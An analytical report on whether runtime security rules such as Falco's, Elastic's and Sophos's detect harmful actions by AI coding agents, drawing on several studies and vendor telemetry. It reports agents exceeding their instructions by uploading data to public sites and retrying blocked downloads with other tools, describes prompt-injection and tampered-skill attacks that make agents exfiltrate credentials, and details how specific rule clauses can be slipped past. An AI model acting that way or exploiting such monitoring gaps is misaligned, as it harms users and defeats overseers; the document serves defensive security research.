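# Do existing runtime detection rules work unchanged on the actions of AI agents?

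## What do runtime detection rules look for, and what does an agent do on a computer?

Runtime detection is the practice of monitoring programs as they run and raising an alarm when one behaves like part of an attack. It monitors system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A runtime detection rule is a written condition on the events recorded from these calls. Security teams wrote most of these rules with servers and human intruders in mind. More recently, AI agents have begun running on the same machines. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out, usually with all the rights of the user who started it. Teams that use agents need to know whether an alarm from their existing rules still indicates an attack.

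In March 2026, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) wrote in *AI coding agents are running on your machines* that many existing detections "apply to agent-initiated activity without modification". Both are researchers at Sysdig, a company that sells runtime security software. They named three groups of attack: reverse shells, in which a command shell on the victim's machine connects out to an attacker and takes commands from them; exfiltration, which means sending data out of a machine without authorisation; and privilege escalation, which means gaining operating-system rights beyond those a program was given.

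The two researchers based the sentence on recordings of system calls from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, the command-line coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which they ran on instrumented machines. However, they published no test of the old rules. In their article, they don't name the rules they had in mind, count alerts or compare an attacked session with an ordinary one. The sentence mainly serves to motivate four new agent-specific rules, which Sysdig distributes to its customers. It is best treated as a hypothesis from people who know the rules well and have a commercial interest in them.

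The reasoning is that a sensor, the component that records events and hands them to the rules, can cover every process that an agent starts, whether or not the agent cooperates. It also tracks process ancestry, the chain of programs that started a given program, so an analyst can trace an event back to the agent. And an agent that opens a reverse shell needs the same system calls as a person who opens one. But according to the same article, conventional monitoring relies on a program's code to limit what the program can do, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, which changes with every use. Hernández and Lo Prete find agents closer to interactive users than to conventional programs. Rules that forbid something outright may still work despite this difference, but rules that depend on knowing what is normal are harder to apply to agents.

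### From a system call to an alert

Falco, an open-source rule engine for Linux, is a useful example because its maintainers publish their rules in full. iximiuz Labs' *Falco*, a lesson for engineers who run container clusters, traces an event through it. When someone starts a shell inside a container, an isolated environment that shares its host's kernel, the shell program is started with the system call `execve`. Falco has already used eBPF, a Linux facility for running checked code in the kernel, to load a small probe there, and the probe sends a record of the call to a Falco process on the same machine. That process adds context, such as the container's name and image, and the rule engine checks the result against its conditions. If a condition is met, Falco fills in a text template with the event's details and issues an alert, which other software can forward to a chat channel or a pager.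 Falco only reports what it detects, while endpoint detection and response (EDR), the security software that monitors laptops and servers, can also block it.

In July 2025 Falco listed 90 rules, of which it shipped 25 as stable. One of the 25, *Terminal shell in container*, covers exactly the case above. Its condition in Falco's *Default Rules* joins six clauses, and all six must hold at once:

| Clause | Meaning |
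|---|---|
| `spawned_process` | a program has just started (the event type) |
| `container` | it runs in a container and not directly on the host |
| `shell_procs` | the program is a shell, such as bash or zsh |
| `proc.tty != 0` | the shell has a terminal |
| `container_entrypoint` | the shell is the way into the container, not the child of a program already at work there |
| `not user_expected_terminal_shell_in_container_conditions` | no local exception applies; each team fills in its own |

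Most of these clauses are macros, which are short names for longer conditions that many rules share. For example, Falco defines `spawned_process` as a completed `execve` event. The rule also has a priority, which the person on duty uses to judge how urgently to respond. Here it is NOTICE, which ranks below WARNING.

The fourth clause requires the shell to have a terminal. In the iximiuz Labs exercise, the rule fires when a student opens a shell with a terminal, but not when the student runs the same shell for one command without a terminal. The clause is there because software constantly starts shells without terminals, and alerts on all of them would make other alerts hard to find. It treats a terminal as a sign of a human visitor, which works badly for agents. If an agent's runtime (the program that runs the loop and starts the tools) gives its shells no terminal, the rule never fires,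 whatever the agent does. If the runtime does provide one and the other clauses hold, the rule fires on harmless work too. On a developer's laptop, the agent often runs outside any container, in which case the second clause already rules out an alert.

A rule can also exempt many programs by name. *Read sensitive file untrusted*, another stable rule, fires at priority WARNING when a program opens a file that holds passwords or other authentication data, but it exempts a long list of programs, including package managers, scheduled jobs, mail and VPN software, and shells. If an agent with sufficient rights prints such a file with the command `cat`, the event carries the name `cat`, which is not exempt, and the rule fires. If the agent's shell reads the file through a redirection instead, the agent gets the same content, but the event carries the name `bash`, which is exempt, and the rule does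 not fire.

Falco's own descriptions show that few of these rules work well without tuning. In its description of *Run shell untrusted*, which looks for shells running under programs that should not start any, Falco warns of noise and advises users to set aside time for tuning. iximiuz Labs recommends running the default rules for a week only to observe, on the rule of thumb that the noisiest 10% of rules produce 90% of the alerts. So for someone testing a published rule set, "unchanged" means the defaults, while for a security team it means the rules as they run today, including the exceptions the team has added over the years. Those exceptions fit the team's machines as they were before agents ran on them.

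### Single events, sequences and baselines

The two Falco rules above judge one system call at a time, with some context about the process behind it, which makes them quick and easy to audit. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses rules of this form to watch agents in isolated virtual machines. Its rules cover reads of credentials, changes to files outside the agent's working directory, programs started from untrusted places or with raised privileges, and connections to hosts outside an approved list. They run on Falco's engine but replace Falco's default rules. This supports half of the Sysdig sentence, since the sensor and the engine evidently handle agents, but it does not test the older default rules.

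Other rules match only when several events occur in a fixed order. Elastic's *Potential Reverse Shell via Child* (2023), a published rule from another security vendor, requires two. First, a shell or the relay tool `socat` makes or accepts a network connection to an address outside the machine itself and a few special ranges. Then, within five seconds and in the same process on the same host, a shell starts with an argument that makes it interactive or a login shell, or `socat` starts one through its exec option. Each event is ordinary alone, but together they resemble someone taking control of the machine remotely. Elastic rates the match as high severity, with a risk score of 73. Requiring the sequence makes the rule more precise, but it also means the rule misses an attack that spreads the steps over different processes or takes more than five seconds between them.

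Other rules compare events with past ones, so they depend on a usable idea of what is ordinary. Elastic's *Choose the right rule type* describes rules that fire when a value, such as a program name, appears for the first time within a chosen period, and rules that use a statistical model of normal behaviour. In practice, threshold rules, which fire once the number of matching events reaches a limit, depend on this too, because somebody has to set the limit and usually does so by looking at ordinary traffic.

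### What an agent leaves in the kernel's record

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture that most agents share: a language model that reasons, a set of tools that act on the system, and a control loop that passes prompts and results between them. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, while the agent runtime is on the user's computer. Its activity forms a recognisable pattern in the events the kernel records.

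Hernández and Lo Prete found the same pattern in all three agents they recorded. The runtime keeps an encrypted connection open to the model provider. When the model calls a tool, the instruction arrives over that connection, and the runtime starts a short-lived shell to run the command. The runtime then sends the output back to the provider, where the model produces the next step, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. For a request such as finding and fixing a bug in a login module, Zheng and colleagues expect file reads, then a compiler, then a test run. All of these are ordinary programs, and they run under the user's own account.

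The pace of an agent's work is less ordinary. In one captured session, the Sysdig researchers counted five turns of the loop in 10 seconds, each with its own disposable bash shell and a call to the provider in between. The kernel logged 64 process starts, several outgoing connections and a process tree several levels deep, while the developer saw one reply. That is almost 13 process starts per turn, but a single command can call many helper programs. These figures come from one session and should not be taken as an average. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report about 3,500 events per session across 4,047 recorded sessions, although they traced only 15 kinds of event.

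Because every command gets a new shell, steps an agent takes in separate turns run in different processes. A sequence rule that requires its events to come from one process, as Elastic's does, can't match across those steps. It still works when the whole attack is in a single command, which is how people usually open a reverse shell.

An agent's own log contains much less detail than a record of its system calls. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that had to find invented references in a bibliography. In one step, the agent wrote and ran a few lines of Python to look up seven titles in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. The log records this step as a single action, but the system calls include 35 connections. They also compared three runs of this task, all of which used the same model and runtime and passed every test. The agent never used the download tool `curl` in the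 first two runs, but in the third it used `curl` 32 times and searched Bing and DuckDuckGo after Crossref returned no clear match. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same commands in the same proportions, the first two runs scored 0.67 against each other, and the third scored 0.36 against either.

A baseline learned from the first two runs would have flagged the third, although nothing was wrong in it. This is a small example, but across many tasks in the same study, repeated runs of one task resembled each other more than they resembled runs of another. That regularity is specific to the task, however, and a sensor on a developer's machine cannot determine which task the developer has typed in.

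The runtimes also differ in ways that affect exceptions to detection rules. Claude Code runs as a binary built with Bun, a JavaScript runtime, at a path that depends on the installation. Codex CLI is a standalone program compiled from Rust, with its own path. Gemini CLI is a script that runs under Node.js, so its process appears as the system's shared Node interpreter, which may also run a web server or a build tool. Hernández and Lo Prete concluded that no single method would recognize all three. A team can exempt Codex CLI from an old rule by naming one executable, but exempting `node` for Gemini CLI would also exempt every other Node program on the machine, including a compromised one.

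### Whose activity is it?

An alert from a process below an agent runtime in the process tree can have at least four causes, which require different responses.

The agent may be doing its assigned task, as in the search for false references. An alert on such work is a false alarm even if the rule matched the event correctly.

An agent may exceed its instructions without an attacker being involved. Bühler and colleagues cite two cases that OpenAI made public after it began, in September 2026, to disclose misaligned actions by its agents. In one, an agent already had the right data on its machine but uploaded it without authorisation to a public paste site to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the other, several agents building a spreadsheet together had been told to use only local files. A fault kept them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through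 a public file-hosting service. Both uploads count as exfiltration, even though no one stole the data.

An agent can also be hijacked, so that it follows an attacker's instructions hidden in content it reads (prompt injection) or in a tampered tool. Zheng and colleagues staged such an attack by telling an agent to download and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page. Hidden text on that page instructed the agent to read `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts, and send it to a collection server as if this were a step of the build. Bühler and colleagues describe a variant that starts from an altered skill, a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. An added line instructs the agent to refresh a cache with a script, which uploads the user's private SSH keys and then performs the validation the task requires. The agent's log records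 one successful tool call, while the system calls show `curl` opening the private key and connecting to a foreign host.

Finally, an intruder who has already broken into a machine may run the agent himself. Any deception about the agent's task then comes from the intruder's own prompt. King and colleagues include similar sessions in their corpus, in which the user's prompt asks for harmful actions under a harmless pretext. Agents also have command-line options that turn off their permission prompts and sandboxes, and Hernández and Lo Prete point out that anyone who can influence how an agent starts can use these options.

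Zheng and colleagues argue that a monitor recording only system events cannot distinguish an agent that writes a data-analysis script from a hijacked one that writes malicious code, because both appear as a shell process writing to a file. Their own system therefore also intercepts the traffic between agent and model and uses a second model to check whether the actions fit the stated goal. Hernández and Lo Prete, by contrast, argue that a rule should target a forbidden read whatever caused it, since prompt injection and a tampered tool may both end in the same read. Such a rule keeps working when attackers find a new way to mislead the model.

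The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different events. In the staged attack, reading `/etc/passwd` is not suspicious in itself, since a plain directory listing reads that file to turn user numbers into names. Sending the file to an unknown server is suspicious. The Sysdig argument holds for events that honest agents almost never cause, while the objection of Zheng and colleagues applies to events that honest agents cause regularly. Telling which events are which requires data on what honest agents do, not just a description of the attack.

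### Four conditions for a rule to transfer

For a security team, a rule transfers unchanged if it remains as useful on agent activity with the same condition, exceptions, threshold and severity. This requires four things to be true.

A rule can only match events that the sensor covers. Falco's current probe needs a Linux kernel of version 5.8 or later, so it cannot observe an agent on a Mac. It also misses anything that happened before the sensor started. Even a sensor that recorded every system call would miss the moment when a hidden instruction changes what a model will do. That change occurs inside the model's computation, as Hernández and Lo Prete concede. It produces no system call, so rules on system calls can only catch what the agent does next.

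The rule must also fire when harm occurs. Recall is the share of harmful sessions in which it fires, where a session is one complete run of an agent on one task. If a rule fires in 150 of 200 harmful sessions, its recall is 75%. King and colleagues count by session because the label "harmful" applies to what a run achieved as a whole, and rarely to a single system call in it.

The rule must also not fire too often on harmless sessions. The share of those on which it fires is its false-positive rate; 40 alerted sessions out of 1,000 harmless ones make 4%. The more events a session contains, the more likely a single-event rule is to misfire at least once. If a rule misfires on one event in 10,000, and the misfires are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in a session of 3,500 events is 1 − 0.9999^3500, or about 30%. The agent that overreaches is hard to classify in this scheme.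 Under the labels of King and colleagues, a session counts as benign if nobody planted an attack in it, so an alert on the unauthorised upload to the paste site would count as a false positive. Most security teams would want that alert, and a fair test requires deciding beforehand how to label such sessions.

For detectors that give each session a score, researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

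Even with good figures on all of these, a rule works unchanged only if its alerts still justify the same response. One of Falco's stable rules fires when someone uses the `find` command to look for files with names like `id_rsa`, the usual name of a private SSH key. Its description attributes such searches to unsophisticated attackers. If a person ran the command, an analyst might isolate the machine and replace the keys. But an agent that a developer has asked to repair a broken SSH login may well start with the same search. The rule would match it correctly, but isolating the machine would interrupt the repair. If the analyst first checks the agent's session log to find out what the developer asked for, the alert now leads to an investigation instead of immediate containment, even though the rule's wording and severity are the same.

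## What happened when Falco's rules were run on recorded agent sessions?

In September 2026, King and colleagues published the most direct test so far of default detection rules on agent activity. They ran a rewritten version of Falco's rules on the 4,047 sessions in their corpus, Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE). At least one rule fired in every session, including those without an attack. This does not clearly refute the Sysdig sentence, because the rewritten rules appear to be broader than the ones Falco distributes, and the corpus does not cover two of the three groups of attack that the Sysdig researchers named.

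### The sessions and their labels

Each session ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in Claude Code inside its own new Docker container. The agent could read and write files, search text, run shell commands and fetch web pages. The researchers used `strace`, a Linux tool, to log system calls made by the agent and every process it started. They also kept the agent's transcript and a list of the tools it could use. The median session lasted 8.8 seconds.

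Each container held one session and one tracer, so every event belonged to a known session. King and colleagues checked this by running 30 sessions, three at a time, and none of the 8,240 logged events appeared in the wrong log. On a developer's laptop, where an agent runs alongside editors, browsers and builds, a team would first have to work out which events belong to the agent. The researchers leave that case to future work.

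About half of the sessions involved MCP servers, separate programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. For the attacks, the researchers edited the source code of real third-party servers, as someone who had taken over the package might. In other sessions, they hid instructions in a file, a web page, a reference document or the agent's memory file, or put the harmful request in the user's own prompt. They used fake credentials and diverted all outside traffic to a server in the lab. Attacks that sent data out used addresses that internet standards reserve for documentation, which no real service uses.

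Planting an attack was not enough to make a session malicious. Each attack design came with a test for its effect, such as opening a credential file and then sending data to the collection address. Only sessions that passed this test count as malicious:

| Label | What happened | Sessions | Role in the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | the planted attack had its effect | 1,358 | positive |
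| Benign | nobody planted an attack | 1,225 | negative |
| Dormant | the agent never used the poisoned tool or content | 1,002 | negative |
| Latent, without a signature | the attack ran but by design leaves no sign in the records | 66 | negative |
| Latent, other | the agent used the poisoned tool or content, but the effect did not appear | 396 | left out |

Counting dormant sessions as negatives is reasonable in a test of runtime rules, since nothing harmful happened on the machine. The labels also favor any detector that reads system calls, which should have helped Falco's rules. Of the 141 attack designs, 70 are tested on system calls alone, so those sessions count as malicious only if the harm shows up in the trace.

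### How the rules were scored

King and colleagues rewrote the conditions in Falco v0.40's default rule file to work on `strace` logs, instead of running Falco itself. Their port covers rules about shells, sensitive files, writes to privileged directories, outbound connections and persistence (ways of keeping access to a machine). They left out every rule that needs information missing from the logs, such as cloud and Kubernetes audit records, kernel module loading, or capabilities (the separate units into which Linux divides the root user's powers).

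They then scored the port in two ways. First, they counted a session as malicious if any rule fired. Every session triggered at least one rule, so recall and the false-positive rate were both 100%, and the verdict could not separate malicious sessions from benign ones. Second, they scored each session by the number of different rules that fired. The AUROC was 0.565 when they split the corpus at random and 0.572 when they split it by attack family. Across the seven families, it ranged from 0.42 for persistence, which is worse than guessing, to 0.78 for resource exhaustion, where an attack makes the agent waste computing power.

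The researchers give separate rates for five rules:

| Rule in the port | Benign sessions | Malicious sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Read sensitive file untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Create hidden file | 99.9% | 100% |
| Run shell untrusted | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Outbound connection to a reserved test address | 0% | 2.7% |
| Outbound connection to a non-standard port | 4.6% | 13.4% |

They attribute the first three rows to the normal behaviour of Claude Code. It starts bash to run commands, writes hidden temporary files, and, as it loads its libraries, opens `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/nsswitch.conf`, a file that tells programs where to look up users and hosts. Claude Code does all of this before any attack begins, and in harmless sessions too.

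If one rule fires in every session, the any-rule verdict flags every session, so both of its rates are 100% regardless of the other rules. That rule doesn't affect the AUROC, because it adds one point to every session's score and leaves their order unchanged. A mistake in the three noisy rules could therefore explain the 100% rates without explaining the poor AUROC.

The two network rules probably account for most of the AUROC's small margin over guessing. For a single yes-or-no rule, the AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between recall and false-positive rate. The port rule on its own gives 0.5 + (0.134 − 0.046)/2 = 0.544. Adding the test-address rule raises this to at most 0.558, if the two never fire on the same session. That is close to the reported 0.565, but the comparison is rough because the reported figure is an average over several test sets.

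### Does the port match Falco's own rules?

King and colleagues promise to release the ported conditions with the corpus. Until then, the best available way to check them is to compare the paper's explanation of why each rule fired with Falco's published rule of the same name.

The published version of *Read sensitive file untrusted* relies on the macro `sensitive_files`, which covers a list of named files under `/etc` and two directories there with settings for administrator rights and logins. `/etc/passwd` is very unlikely to be on that list, because even a plain directory listing reads it and the rule would fire constantly. The exceptions in Falco's condition also suggest this, since they cover programs that read the login configuration and `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps password hashes. `/etc/nsswitch.conf` contains no secrets. If the port counts `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/nsswitch.conf`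 as sensitive, as the researchers' explanation implies, it is broader than Falco's rule, and the 100% rate does not apply to that rule.

*Run shell untrusted* similarly differs from the researchers' description of Falco's defaults as treating any shell start as an anomaly. Its `protected_shell_spawner` clause limits the rule to shells that start under programs on a protected list. The exceptions that follow name nginx, PostgreSQL, Redis and RabbitMQ, among others, which suggests that the list is largely server software of this kind. A bash shell that starts directly under Claude Code should not match unless a team has added the agent to the list. An agent asked to repair a database might still trigger the rule by making the database server start a shell, but that would not happen in 99% of sessions.

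The hidden-file rule, *Create Hidden Files or Directories*, really does have a broad published condition. It matches almost any new file or directory with a dot at the start of any component of its path, apart from some excluded directories. If a team enabled the rule, Claude Code's temporary files could well trigger it. But it is not active by default. Falco places it in the sandbox group, one of four maturity levels (stable, incubating, sandbox and deprecated), and also marks it as disabled. A team would have to install the sandbox rules and then enable this one, whose description includes a warning about noise.

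The size of the rule set suggests that the port drew on more than the defaults. King and colleagues count about 100 rules in the default file, whereas Falco ships only its 25 stable ones. Falco separated the stable rules from the rest before v0.40, since its documentation for version 0.36.2 already lists the incubating and sandbox rules as separate files. The two counts come from different dates, but a difference of about 75 rules is too large for ordinary revisions to explain.

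Neither network rule has a counterpart among the stable rules in Falco's overview. The closest is a rule for SSH connections on non-standard ports, which covers one kind of program and a few ports. The test-address rule works on ACE because the researchers chose those addresses as destinations for stolen data, but a real attacker would not use them. King and colleagues attribute the lift from these two rules to signatures that the default rule set lacks. Results from the ported rules may therefore overstate both Falco's false alarms and its ability to tell the classes apart.

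The port also differs from Falco in smaller ways. By default, Falco stops at the first matching rule, so an event that satisfies two rules normally produces one alert. Counting every matching rule can therefore overstate the number of different alerts an analyst would receive. The port can also miss alerts that Falco would raise. The stable rule *Drop and execute new binary in container* fires when a container runs a program that was not in its original image, but checking this requires information from the container's file system that is absent from an `strace` log. An agent doing legitimate work would meet this condition if it compiled a program in a container and ran it.

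If the published rules had run instead, they would probably have raised fewer alerts, though they wouldn't necessarily have worked better. The fake credentials in ACE are mostly under the container user's home directory, outside the `/etc` paths that the sensitive-file rule covers. Two stable rules look for `find` and `grep` searches for keys and passwords, but an agent that already knows the path can open the file without searching. Another covers SSH keys, but only if the program reaches them through a path that uses `../` to leave its own directory. Falco's broader rule for reads of SSH directories is in the incubating group, so it doesn't load by default. Judging from the text of the rules, the defaults might therefore have missed many of the thefts in the corpus, but nobody has measured this on ACE.

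### Is "any rule fires" a fair verdict?

Falco issues alerts about events and gives no verdict on sessions, although King and colleagues call the any-rule verdict its deployed convention. Several of Falco's rules exist to provide context. Falco suggests using the alert for a terminal shell in a container as an audit record while examining other alerts from the same container. It also suggests recording the start of a privileged container, which has extensive access to the host, because another alert from inside it would be more suspicious. Under the any-rule verdict, such a record alone counts as proof of an attack.

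Counting the rules that fired also gives a notice about a hidden file the same weight as a critical alert about a known exploit. An attack that sets off one precise rule therefore scores lower than legitimate work that sets off two vague ones. Each rule's recall and false-positive rate are more useful to a security team, but the study reports them for only five rules.

The any-rule score still matters because it measures how many sessions would give an analyst at least one alert to read. If the port were faithful, a team that changed nothing would get alerts from every Claude Code session. It would probably silence the three noisy rules on the first day. The rule set would then be modified, but only slightly, and the remaining rules might still be useful. King and colleagues did not repeat the any-rule test without the three rules.

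The non-standard-port rule is an example of what might remain. Suppose a team runs 1,000 agent sessions and 10 of them are attacks. At the measured rates, the rule would fire on about 46 harmless sessions and one or two attacks. This may be acceptable for a rule that adds detail to other alerts, but not for one that pages someone at night.

### What trained detectors found in the same traces

A low score for the rules could also mean that system calls contain too little information to tell the sessions apart. To test this, King and colleagues trained seven detectors on the corpus and tested them with system-call evidence alone. They divided the attacks into seven families, removed each family in turn from the training data, measured how well each detector recognised it, and averaged the results.

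The port of Falco's rules scored an AUROC of 0.572 on the seven tests. On the same tests, two detectors built from decision trees, AdaBoost and XGBoost, scored 0.733 and 0.750, and two general-purpose models for tables of numbers, TabICL and TabPFN, scored 0.764 and 0.777. These four detectors use 57 numbers per session, such as how often each system call occurred and how many addresses the session contacted. Three small language models scored 0.882 to 0.922 after extra training on the corpus.

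The class statistics help explain why counts worked better than rules. In both classes, the median session started 7 programs and contacted 11 external addresses. But at the 99th percentile, malicious sessions started 23,453 programs, compared with 63 for benign sessions. A rule that checks whether a shell has started gives the same result in both classes. A detector that counts program starts can recognise the extreme sessions, and a hand-written threshold rule probably could too.

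The best AUROC, 0.922, came from Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. It received a short text summary of each trace that listed all network addresses and all paths under `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files. The attacks used reserved addresses, so the model could have scored well partly by recognising the researchers' test equipment. To check this, King and colleagues masked most addresses and path names and retrained the model, and the AUROC fell to 0.759. It fell to 0.620 when they masked them only in the test data, without retraining.

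Masking removes some real evidence along with the artificial clues, since a destination address can help identify an attack. Even so, the masked score of 0.759 is close to what the four number-based detectors scored without seeing any addresses or names. Roughly 0.73 to 0.78 is therefore a safer estimate than 0.922 of how well unfamiliar attacks can be detected from the traces. This reduces the advantage over the Falco port from as much as 0.35 to about 0.16 to 0.21. The uncertainty is large, with standard errors of about 0.08 to 0.09 for both the port and the four number-based detectors.

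The gap was much wider when training and test data contained the same kinds of attack. XGBoost scored 0.931 (standard error 0.015) and the port scored 0.565 (standard error 0.039), so in that setting the traces contain information that the rules did not use. The comparison is uneven, because the detectors were trained on thousands of sessions of the same agent, while the rules were written for servers. A fairer comparison would be with Falco after a week of tuning on benign agent sessions, which the study did not include.

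### The second agent runtime

The three noisy rules fired because of Claude Code's routine behavior, so another runtime might set off different ones. King and colleagues recorded another 592 sessions using a different model, Mistral's Devstral 2, in a small Python program they wrote. This runtime handles tool calls inside its own process and keeps the results in memory, whereas Claude Code writes cache files to disk. The new sessions covered five of the seven attack families. The researchers trained or prompted four detectors with ACE sessions from one family at a time, then tested them on the same family in the new runtime.

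Llama, again using only system-call evidence, averaged 0.849. Its scores ranged from 1.000 for command injection, in which the agent runs an attacker's shell command, to 0.605 for credential theft. The other three detectors also read the transcript and the tool list. XGBoost averaged 0.842, and Qwen3-80B, a language model given two labelled examples per family but no extra training, reached 0.998. TabPFN fell to 0.662.

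The researchers traced TabPFN's failure to one input, the number of paths under `/tmp`. Every session in the original corpus had at least one such path, because Claude Code stores temporary files there. But 57% of the new sessions had none, and the detector wrongly treated this difference between runtimes as evidence about attacks. Exceptions in hand-written rules can fail in the same way. If a team writes an exception for Claude Code's temporary files, it may do nothing for the next agent the team installs.

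The researchers did not include the Falco port in this second test, so it is unknown whether its 100% false-positive rate holds for any agent other than Claude Code. Their conclusion that off-the-shelf rule engines are "near-random on interactive-agent workloads" is based on one partly rewritten engine and one runtime with one model.

### Reverse shells and privilege escalation

None of ACE's 12 attack mechanics is a reverse shell. Even if some sessions had contained one, the port could not have used Falco's main stable rule for detecting it. That rule fires when a process in a container uses a variant of the `dup` system call to redirect its input or output to a network connection, and `dup` was not among the 15 kinds of system call the researchers recorded. Falco also has a stable rule for `netcat`, a networking tool that can give a remote machine access to a shell. The port could have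 included this rule because it needs only a record of a process starting, but the corpus has no category of attack to test it on.

Privilege escalation is missing for similar reasons. Some of Falco's rules for detecting it depend on `setuid`, `chmod` or `unshare`, calls that can change a process's user, a file's permissions or the part of the system a process can reach. None of the three was recorded, and the port also left out the rules on capabilities and kernel modules. King and colleagues acknowledge the limit in their comparison with a threat list from OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software risks, where they mark "Privilege Compromise" as only partly covered, through leaked credentials.

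Exfiltration is the only group in the Sysdig sentence that the corpus covers well, with 508 of the 1,358 malicious sessions in the credential-exfiltration family. For this group, the results are evidence against the rules working unchanged. The port could not separate theft from ordinary work, and the published defaults appear to contain no stable rule for directly reading a credential file in a home directory. But the Sysdig researchers claimed only that many existing detections apply, and they may have had their company's commercial rules in mind. King and colleagues say Sysdig's product shares Falco's architecture and rule language, though they did not test its rules.

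## Which rules does ordinary agent work set off on developers' machines?

On developers' Windows machines, the rules that most often block an agent protect stored credentials or forbid suspicious ways of running programs, according to a security vendor's data from its customers' computers. These computers run commercial rules with exceptions that the rules' makers have added over the years, so the setting is more realistic than the ACE corpus, in which a rewritten set of Falco's rules fired in every session. But vendors publish only percentages and selected examples, not the underlying sessions.

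The most detailed account is *When AI agents look like attackers*, by Sophos, a company that sells endpoint security. Its analysts took seven days of Windows telemetry from June 2026 and picked out the rule hits in processes started by an agent such as Claude Code, Cursor or Codex. They grouped the hits by tactic, using the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They counted machines rather than hits, so an agent that sets off a rule fifty times on one laptop counts the same as one that sets it off once.

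Some of the company's rules block an action, while others silently record it:

| Tactic | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access (getting at passwords and other secrets) | 56.2% | 10% or less |
| Execution (running code in ways attackers favour) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | 4.1% or less | 38.5% |
| Command and control (communicating with a compromised machine) | 4.1% or less | 34.0% |

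Sophos attributes the silent hits to the network calls, child processes and command lines that agents constantly produce. Developers don't notice silent hits, but a blocking hit interrupts the agent's work. Another 4.1% of the blocking hits came from a group of rules called Adaptive Attack Protection. In every case the analysts examined, the agent had tried to run a program with a low reputation score, and none of the programs appeared malicious. A program that an agent has just compiled would have a low score because no other machine has run it before.

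### Correct alarms about harmless work

Security teams often use "false positive" for any alert without an attack behind it, which covers two different situations. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that review alerts. The practitioners distinguished false alarms, where no security-related event took place, from what one of them called benign triggers, where the rule correctly detects what it describes but the activity has a legitimate purpose.

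One manager told the researchers about a customer who sells drop tables, a kind of furniture. Every sale raised an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that sends unauthorized commands to a database, because "drop table" is also a database command. These were false alarms by the definition above. The same manager's clients also received many accurate alerts about vulnerable versions of Java that they had chosen to keep. Microsoft makes the same distinction in the form analysts use to close an incident, which has one option for incorrect alert logic and another for activity that is "suspicious but expected".

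A false alarm means the rule needs a better condition, but with a benign trigger the condition already works, and the organisation has to decide whether to allow the behaviour.

Benign activity triggers Creds_3b, the most frequent credential rule in the Sophos data. The rule accounts for 42.6% of the blocking hits in its category. It fires when a process decrypts credentials saved by a browser using the Data Protection API, the Windows service for encrypting a user's secrets. Attackers want these credentials because a stolen session cookie, the token that keeps a user logged in, can get them past multi-factor authentication. Sophos' *Active adversaries increasingly exploit stolen session cookies to bypass MFA* (2022) describes attackers stealing cookies with password-stealing malware such as Raccoon Stealer.

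In the agent case, Claude Code was using GStack, a popular package of skills for coding agents. Its `/browse` skill connects the agent to a Chromium browser to automate tasks on websites. To make this connection, the skill started a chain of programs that ended in PowerShell, a Windows command shell, which decrypted the browser data and printed the result. Sophos considers the session almost certainly harmless and the alert correct.

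Both judgements can be right because the rule never depended on intent. It relies on a protection called CookieGuard, which, according to a HitmanPro support page, stops any application other than the browser from taking the browser's passwords or cookies, "malicious or not". The Sysdig researchers argued for this kind of rule against forbidden reads. But an analyst who once treated this alert as a theft in progress now has to find out whether the developer installed a browsing skill.

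In a second case, which is harder to classify, Claude Code ended several browser processes and then ran a Python script, `decrypt_wp_pass.py`, that read the browser's credential stores. It also ran `cmdkey /list`, which lists the account names, but not the passwords, of logins saved in Windows Credential Manager. An intruder would use this command to learn which logins are saved. Sophos does not link the command to a particular rule, but says it would be enough on its own to get one of its analysts on a call.

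Claude Code was running with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, so it did not have to ask the developer before each step. The script's name suggests password recovery, but a thief could choose the same name. Without knowing what the developer requested, an analyst cannot tell from the process tree and command lines whether the activity was benign or a theft. The alert warranted an investigation in either case.

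### Formatting, downloads and startup scripts

Exec_16a is the clearest example of a rule that did not work unchanged. Sophos wrote it more than five years ago to catch malicious PowerShell that used a particular kind of string formatting as mild obfuscation. Attackers use such tricks to break up suspicious words so that a simple text search of the command line misses them. Agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting, but with no apparent aim of hiding anything. If the rule is supposed to detect concealment, these are false alarms, and Sophos has already tightened the rule's condition to reduce them.

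Two other rules cover downloads through tools that come with Windows. `certutil` manages certificates and `bitsadmin` manages background transfers, but both can also fetch a file from the internet. Attackers like them because they are already on the machine and administrators trust them. Codex used both while trying to download a Python installer from python.org:

| Time | Command | Rule that blocked it |
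|---|---|---|
| 06:47:35 | `certutil` with the installer's address | Lateral_1b |
| 06:47:36 | `certutil`, same address, different output path | Lateral_1b |
| 06:57:44 | several more variations of the `certutil` command | Lateral_1b |
| 06:57:47 | `bitsadmin` with the same address | Exec_5a |

Both rules correctly identified the download method, and the purpose was harmless, so these were benign triggers too. According to Sophos, switching methods after a block, as happened here, used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script. When a command fails, a script usually stops or repeats it. Choosing a different tool for the same job requires some understanding of what the failed command was for, so on a machine where that tool had little ordinary use, the likely explanation was a person with a goal. An agent can make the same switch within seconds because it reads the error message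 and gets the next command from a language model.

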